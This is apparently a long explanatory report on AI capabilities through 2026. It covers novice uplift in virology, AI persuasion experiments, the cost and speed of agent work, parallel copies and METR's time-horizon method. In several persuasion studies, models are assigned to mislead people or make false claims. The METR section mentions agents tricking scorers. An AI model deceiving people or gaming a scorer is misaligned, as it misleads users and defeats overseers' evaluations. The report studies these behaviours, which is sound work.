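The test has lasted longer than GPQA. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, still uses the text-only part of a 279-question version. It describes the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

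### What novices can do with the models' advice

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had, usually the internet. A model's own score does not show how much it helps someone else.

Novices did much better on written tasks when they had AI. Zhang and colleagues gave people with little or no biology experience hours to work on difficult questions, with or without models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. Only ten people took the written tests, alternating between the two conditions, so the result depends heavily on how those ten used the models.

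The novices also failed to use some of the models' ability. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% with AI, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. On HLE, they scored 27.8% with AI, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone, but a few participants had found the questions posted online. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for people too. When novices with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time.

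The UK AI Security Institute found a similar benefit for writing protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Compared with novices who had only the internet, novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the gain in percentage points depends on the starting level. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% with AI. If half had succeeded, it would mean about 82%.

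### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices did hands-on laboratory work. Earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer. Most of the team works at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The novices, mainly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions each.

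All participants could search the web and watch videos. A statistician randomly chose 77 of them to also have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and which materials to request. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

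The five tasks modelled parts of the work of producing a virus, and the main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it. The researchers had expected far more successes when they chose the size of the trial, and so had the biologists and skilled forecasters they surveyed.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
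|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had only nine successes, too few to show whether AI affected this outcome. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

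Results on the individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the success rate with AI was on average an estimated 1.4 times the rate without it, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

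### Why high scores gave so little help

One explanation is tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Examples include judging by eye whether cells are healthy and keeping a sample free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But growing cells also depends on tacit skill, and more than half the participants managed it without AI, which also seemed to help most with that task.

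Participants had much more trouble with molecular cloning, which involves assembling DNA. They needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got both wrong through errors of knowledge and reasoning. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner, but were about as likely as those without it to request the correct ones. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that models struggled to complete DNA designs. A model with a high average score on virology questions can therefore still be weak at the step where a project fails.

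User error probably also mattered. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may leave out a crucial detail or accept a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could analyse photographs. However, people who used the models more were not measurably more successful at growing cells. By contrast, the Institute reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. It had not yet published those studies in detail, and the heavier users may have succeeded because they were more persistent.

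The trial and the Institute's protocol study are compatible, because writing a feasible plan is only an early part of the work. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps in the trial, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. AI helped people start and get further, but very few in either group completed the core tasks within eight weeks.

The trial may understate what a determined group could do with AI, since participants had only four hours of training in using the models and could not work on the tasks outside the sessions. Newer tools designed for biology also make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. But the trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one process.

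## Persuasion: models against human persuaders

In the laboratory trial, the models' advice was useful only if a novice could carry it out at the bench. Persuasion has no such step, because a model's text can directly change what a reader believes or does.

### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers measure persuasion as a change in belief or behaviour that would not have happened otherwise. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, hold a conversation, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. In its simplest form, the effect is:

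effect = average final rating with persuasion − average final rating in the control group

An effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so it does not show how many people changed sides.

Effects also depend on the format. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction. Lasting influence is harder to achieve than an immediate effect in either format, and researchers can only detect it by questioning people again weeks or months later.

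### A quiz with paid persuaders

Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a persuader has informed or misled someone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a quiz. Of the 1,242 people recruited online, 888 took the quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts.

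A fifth of the quiz-takers worked alone. The rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they argued for.

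| Share of answers that followed the persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |

These shares overstate the persuaders' influence, because people working alone got 70.2% of questions right and so already chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. Claude's attempts to mislead people lowered their accuracy by 15.1 points from that level, and humans' attempts lowered it by 7.8 points. Honest arguments from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and those from humans raised it by 7.8.

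Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz-taker had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, Claude's later success rate was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders showed no such drop. A deceptive model may therefore do better with many strangers than with one person who can check its claims.

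The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 outperformed the first experiment's human persuaders by about 3 points overall, a difference that was not statistically significant, but it was still better than them at misleading people.

### Debates with and without personal data

A model might choose better arguments if it has information about the person it is debating. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 people in short online debates. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the debates, the opponent had the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

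GPT-4 with this data had 81.2% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent who lacked it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This corresponds to a 64.4% chance that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two, leaving out ties. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the data, GPT-4 had no statistically clear lead over people.

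The original article also concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in an *Author Correction* (September 2026). They had made a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than people, but the experiment cannot show how much the data contributed.

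Other experiments suggest that personalisation contributes little. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a 2024 experiment, found that GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than generic ones, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage either. In the much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point.

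### Why reviews found no average difference

AI persuasion looks less impressive in reviews that pool many experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models led humans by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, that lead would be 0.6 points. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a larger review, by Huang and Wang, of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. In that review, AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

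The seven studies include the quiz and the GPT-4 debates, but most of the others used older models or weaker formats. Of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues extracted, seven used a single message rather than a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Their search ended in May 2025. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular system performs.

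Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation statistically, and estimated that models did about half a standard deviation better against humans in conversations than in single messages. But they had only 12 data points for five explanatory variables, and the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4. Experiments that vary one feature at a time give better evidence.

### What made models more persuasive

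In a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant.

| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.59 |
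| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for companies' finished models | 0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

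The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in post-training, the training that follows the first stage. That difference had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in computing power, which added an estimated 3.19 points.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one the reward model rated highest. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so people who can't afford the largest systems can also use persuasive AI.

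The changes that most increased persuasion also tended to make models state more facts. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim went with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values were less persuasive than facts.

### The cost to accuracy

When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. In those settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

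The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy and persuasiveness therefore need not conflict, but a developer who rewards a model only for persuasion cannot be sure it will also be accurate.

Listeners' own judgment gives them little protection against false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study with stronger models, found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). In the quiz, by contrast, people often had an answer in mind that they could stick to.

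### Debating champions and professional fundraisers

In most earlier comparisons, the human persuaders were ordinary online workers. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues used much stronger ones, including debaters. It covered 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026, and those with debaters took place mostly in late 2025. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

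| Human persuaders | Effect on political attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their own past conversations. In the two experiments, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 after it. None of the 275 people in these experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

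The AI's lead came from how much it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' speed and limited its messages to about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The researchers changed speed and length together, so they can't tell how much each mattered.

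The models were no better than the best debaters at choosing 50 words, but they could assemble a long, relevant case immediately. The test conditions may have widened the gap, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff with a library of prepared answers might do better. The experiments also did not test speech, which would limit how fast an AI could deliver its arguments.

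Quantity does not explain every result. In the 2025 debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences per stage, less than its human opponents, but did at least as well. Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's advantage in the quiz to emphatic words such as "completely", but in the 2026 experiments the AI used fewer such words than people did.

A separate experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI could therefore get people to act, although the action cost them at most £1. The canvassers also had to work by text instead of face to face.

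### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained one month after a conversation. For the 2026 study, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

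When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a measurable effect on how much participants donated. A single conversation can therefore be enough to win an immediate donation or a vote the next day, but it is a weak way to keep someone's loyalty for a year. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, or people might learn to discount the model's arguments, as they did in the quiz.

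### From attitudes to votes

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the United States, Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved more than 2 points towards Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about 10 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

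Participants' stated votes moved less. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada, the chatbot for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, raised his share by 5.0 points. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that David Rand, a senior author, said roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched. Some published comparisons come close to that figure because they compare one candidate's chatbot with the other's, which adds together two opposing effects, whereas a campaign would get only the effect of its own chatbot.

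A rough calculation shows what such an effect could mean in an election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average American attitude shift at 2 to 3 points, and report that about a third of it remained after a month. If a shift of 2.5 points produced the 2.1-point change in stated votes, each point of attitude was worth about 0.85 percentage points of votes. Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to chat one month before an election, and 5% hold a full conversation:

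1,000,000 × 5% × 2.5 × 0.85% × 1/3 ≈ 350 extra votes

The 5% is a guess. The calculation also assumes that these voters respond like the study's participants, that they vote as they said they would, that voting intentions fade at the same rate as attitudes, and that the other side does not react. If the conversations took place the day before the election, the effect would have no time to fade and the gain would be about 1,060 votes. If every extra vote came from the opposing candidate, the margin would change by twice the number of votes gained.

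By comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But advertising can reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot, so a chatbot's larger effect per person does not guarantee more votes.

In these election experiments, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one on a 100-point accuracy scale, although the researchers had told both to stick to facts. A group balanced between Democrats and Republicans generally agreed with the automated fact-checker's ratings.

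### Getting people to talk

The participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay. In the 2026 study, political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside an experiment, a chatbot must compete for attention with everything else on a person's phone, and identity checks on messaging services may stop it from contacting people at all. Exposure to political messages also varies far more between people than persuasiveness varies between messages, so reaching more people can matter more than persuading each one better.

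Some evidence suggests that attention is not such a severe limit. Participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could leave with full pay after two exchanges, but stayed for seven on average. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not been shown to make it less persuasive.

The models' safeguards did not prevent their use for political persuasion in an August 2025 experiment on immigration and the minimum wage. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

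Trust is another limit, which these experiments did not test. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, whereas friends, doctors and local organisers start with a relationship. A model that beats a stranger by 5 points may still be less persuasive than someone the listener has known for years.

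## Speed, cost and parallel copies

In the persuasion experiments, models beat elite debaters mainly because they could write much more in the same time. This speed matters directly in a live conversation. For most work, it matters less than the time to finish a task, the cost of each accepted result, and the number of copies of a model that can run at once. A model can write hundreds of times faster than a person and still be only slightly cheaper at producing work that a client will pay for.

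METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, measures them on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. They take fewer steps because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR gives no exact figure because the time varies greatly with the scaffold and the company that runs the model. Its human experts also start without knowing the project, so agents would have a smaller lead over employees who already know the code.

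### Office work, before and after review

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of 2025 models with paid experts. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, contributed its 1,320 tasks. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. For 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and human experts. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time.

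The experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, which would cost $361 at typical wages. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents, making it 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. Those figures exclude the time a professional spent reviewing each result, which was another 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5's work beat the expert's only 39.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older GPT-4o.

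The table shows the gain over an expert working alone. A figure below 1 means the work was slower or more expensive with the model than without it.

| How the expert uses the model | GPT-5, speed | GPT-5, cost | GPT-4o, speed | GPT-4o, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first result without checking | 90× | 474× | 327× | 5,172× |
| Checks one result and redoes the task if it falls short | 1.12× | 1.18× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
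| Keeps trying until a result is good enough | 1.39× | 1.63× | 0.46× | 0.53× |

GPT-4o was much cheaper to run than GPT-5, but experts would have spent more time reviewing its failures than its successes saved them.

These estimates use a strict standard for GPT-5, counting its work as a failure unless it beats the expert's. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine the losing results, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a buyer accepted everything else, GPT-5's success rate would be roughly 80%, and it would be more than three times cheaper than the expert, even including the cost of review.

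In other ways the estimates favor AI. The tasks came with complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or about 2% of all its work.

### The cost of an accepted result

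The last row of the table follows from a simple formula:

expected cost per accepted result = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / success rate

If half of all runs succeed, a buyer needs two on average to get one good result, and pays for both runs and both checks. A GPT-5 run costs $0.76, a check costs $86, and 39% of runs succeed, so a good result costs ($0.76 + $86) / 0.39, or about $222 on average, compared with $361 for the expert.

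Suppose that a run costs $5, a check costs $50 and half of the runs succeed. An accepted result then costs $55 / 0.5 = $110, while an expert charges $400. The model loses its advantage if the success rate falls below 13.75%, or if the success rate stays at 50% and a check costs more than $195. Other combinations look like this:

| Success rate | Free automatic check | $50 check | $150 check |
|---|---|---|---|
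| 50% | $10 | $110 | $310 |
| 25% | $20 | $220 | $620 |
| 10% | $50 | $550 | $1,550 |

When checking is free, a correct result from a model that fails nine times out of ten still costs only an eighth of the expert's price. This is why cheap models are useful for work that a computer can test.

The formula assumes that the checker catches every mistake. If the checker misses one faulty result in ten and each miss costs $3,000, mistakes add an average of $150 to every run. A good result then costs ($5 + $50 + $150) / 0.5 = $410, slightly more than the expert's fee. (Experts make mistakes too, so a full comparison would add the cost of theirs.)

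The simple formula also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which METR's results contradict. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was about 50%, but retrying didn't help on the third it always failed. A buyer who can't tell in advance which tasks those are has to give up at some point and pay the expert. With the prices above, and a 50% chance on the mixed tasks, the average cost is about $250 whether the buyer gives up after one, two or three attempts. That is still less than the expert's $400, but more than twice what the formula predicts.

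### Short and long time limits

An AI agent's advantage over human experts also depends on how long both have to work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites results from the 2024 benchmark RE-Bench, where agents scored four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32. Over the extra 30 hours, the experts' scores therefore grew by a factor eight times as large as the agents' did.

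Later models kept making progress for longer. METR's tests, which include RE-Bench tasks, estimate a model's time horizon. The 50% horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Similarly, a person won AtCoder's ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, but OpenAI's system won the two-day final in 2026. These results don't repeat RE-Bench's 32-hour comparison, but they show that an extra day no longer guaranteed people the lead.

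Spending more money on a run brings diminishing returns too. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. He divided a given budget by the length of the longest task that a model could finish on that budget in half its attempts. By comparison, a software engineer costs about $120 an hour, whether the task takes one hour or eight.

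GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of task length on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost of an attempt rose from about $10 to $240. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most economical and $350 an hour on tasks of about an hour and a half, the limit of its ability. Grok 4 was far cheaper, at 40 cents an hour rising to $13. Half of these attempts fail, so a success costs about twice as much, not counting the cost of checking it.

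The dollar figures for OpenAI's models are probably too high. METR estimated their prices from those of o1, an older model, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. The chart also shows spending limits, and many successful runs stop well short of the limit. It is therefore better evidence of how costs rise with task length than of the costs themselves. The longest tasks a model can manage cost far more than the rest, but a typical success in 2025 probably cost much less than an engineer would have.

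### Prices and capacity by late 2026

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

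The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to under 5-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies by subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only about 3-fold on AIME problems.

Cheaper runs only slightly reduce the cost of work that people have to check. In the example with a $5 run and a $50 check, a 13-fold cut in the run's price lowers the cost of an accepted result only from $110 to about $101. With a free automatic check, the same cut lowers it from $10 to 77 cents. To make most office work much cheaper, developers have to raise the success rate or reduce the time people spend checking.

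Low success rates on real work were still a problem in late 2026. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that it tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on the supply of chips. In October 2025, Epoch AI roughly estimated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that AI could already do. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

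The world's capacity to run agents has since grown quickly. It rose an estimated 4.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, November 2026), while raw computing power rose only 2.6-fold. The capacity estimate also reflects memory and communication between chips, which Li added to Epoch AI's measure (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026).

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run on all the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. Running the most capable models around the clock, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. But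 these estimates measure running time, and the number of accepted results depends on what the agents can do and how well the work divides among them.

### Work that divides among copies

A thousand copies of a model can solve a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems in about an hour by taking one each. Searching a huge collection of documents for one fact can be split up just as well. METR's example of work that can't be split up is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

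Most projects contain both kinds of work. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies split the rest evenly, the greatest possible gain in speed is:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that run on many processors, also limits how much parallel copies of a model can speed up a project. If a fifth of the project has to be done in sequence, ten copies finish it about 3.6 times faster than one, and ten thousand copies finish it just under five times faster. These figures ignore the time the copies spend coordinating.

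The most striking success of parallel work so far is the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An internal OpenAI system proved that the equations for the smooth flow of a fluid can break down, which had been an open question for about 90 years. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person.

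Hard proofs are well suited to many agents working at the same time, because the agents can try different approaches and only one has to succeed. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. However, we can't tell from the result how much 10,000 agents added over 1,000. The agents' starting point is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

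Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed. They solve more problems in the same time, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Naam also notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6 times. Naam acknowledges that few experiments have tested large groups of agents, so better ways of dividing work could change this conclusion.

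### Copies that make the same mistakes

A thousand copies of one model have learned the same things and tend to have the same gaps, whereas a thousand human experts have different training and experience, so one may succeed where another fails. If ten copies each had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, at least one would succeed on 99.9% of tasks. But GPT-5 always fails a third of the tasks in METR's tests, so either ten or ten thousand copies would succeed on about 67%.

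Shared errors also weaken averages. Suppose 100 copies each estimate the cost of building a bridge, and the average of their estimates becomes the forecast. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is r, then n copies are worth only this many independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the 100 copies are equivalent to about 4.8 independent estimators, and adding more copies can never raise that number above five. If all the copies have learned the same wrong price for steel, averaging does not remove the error, and their agreement may make the forecast look more reliable than it is. Using different models, or giving copies different information, helps to the extent that it makes their errors less alike.

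Even when the copies produce different answers, someone has to find the good one. A computer can test 10,000 candidate programs or proofs cheaply. But if the copies write 10,000 business plans and an expert charges $50 to review each, reviewing them all costs $500,000.

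## Long tasks and reliability

An agent needs much less checking if it can finish a day's work alone and almost always gets it right. METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks an agent can finish. How consistently it succeeds is harder to measure, and improved much less clearly in 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks. Its revised set has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a small machine learning model, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.

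About four people usually attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a paper by two statisticians at UC Berkeley. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

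Next, an agent attempts each task six times, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. METR's staff look for runs where the agent tricked the scorer instead of doing the task, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the task takes people. The 50% and 80% horizons, h50 and h80, are the task lengths at which it passes through those percentages. For a task of length t, the curve is:

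p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h50)^b), where b = ln 4 / ln(h50 / h80)

The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 4 comes from the 80% success rate, which is odds of 4 to 1.

METR's report on GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. That makes b = 1.386 / ln(137 / 25) = 0.815. For a five-minute task and a 16-hour (960-minute) task, the curve gives:

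p(5) = 1 / (1 + (5 / 137)^0.815) = 1 / 1.067, or about 94%

p(960) = 1 / (1 + (960 / 137)^0.815) = 1 / 5.89, or about 17%

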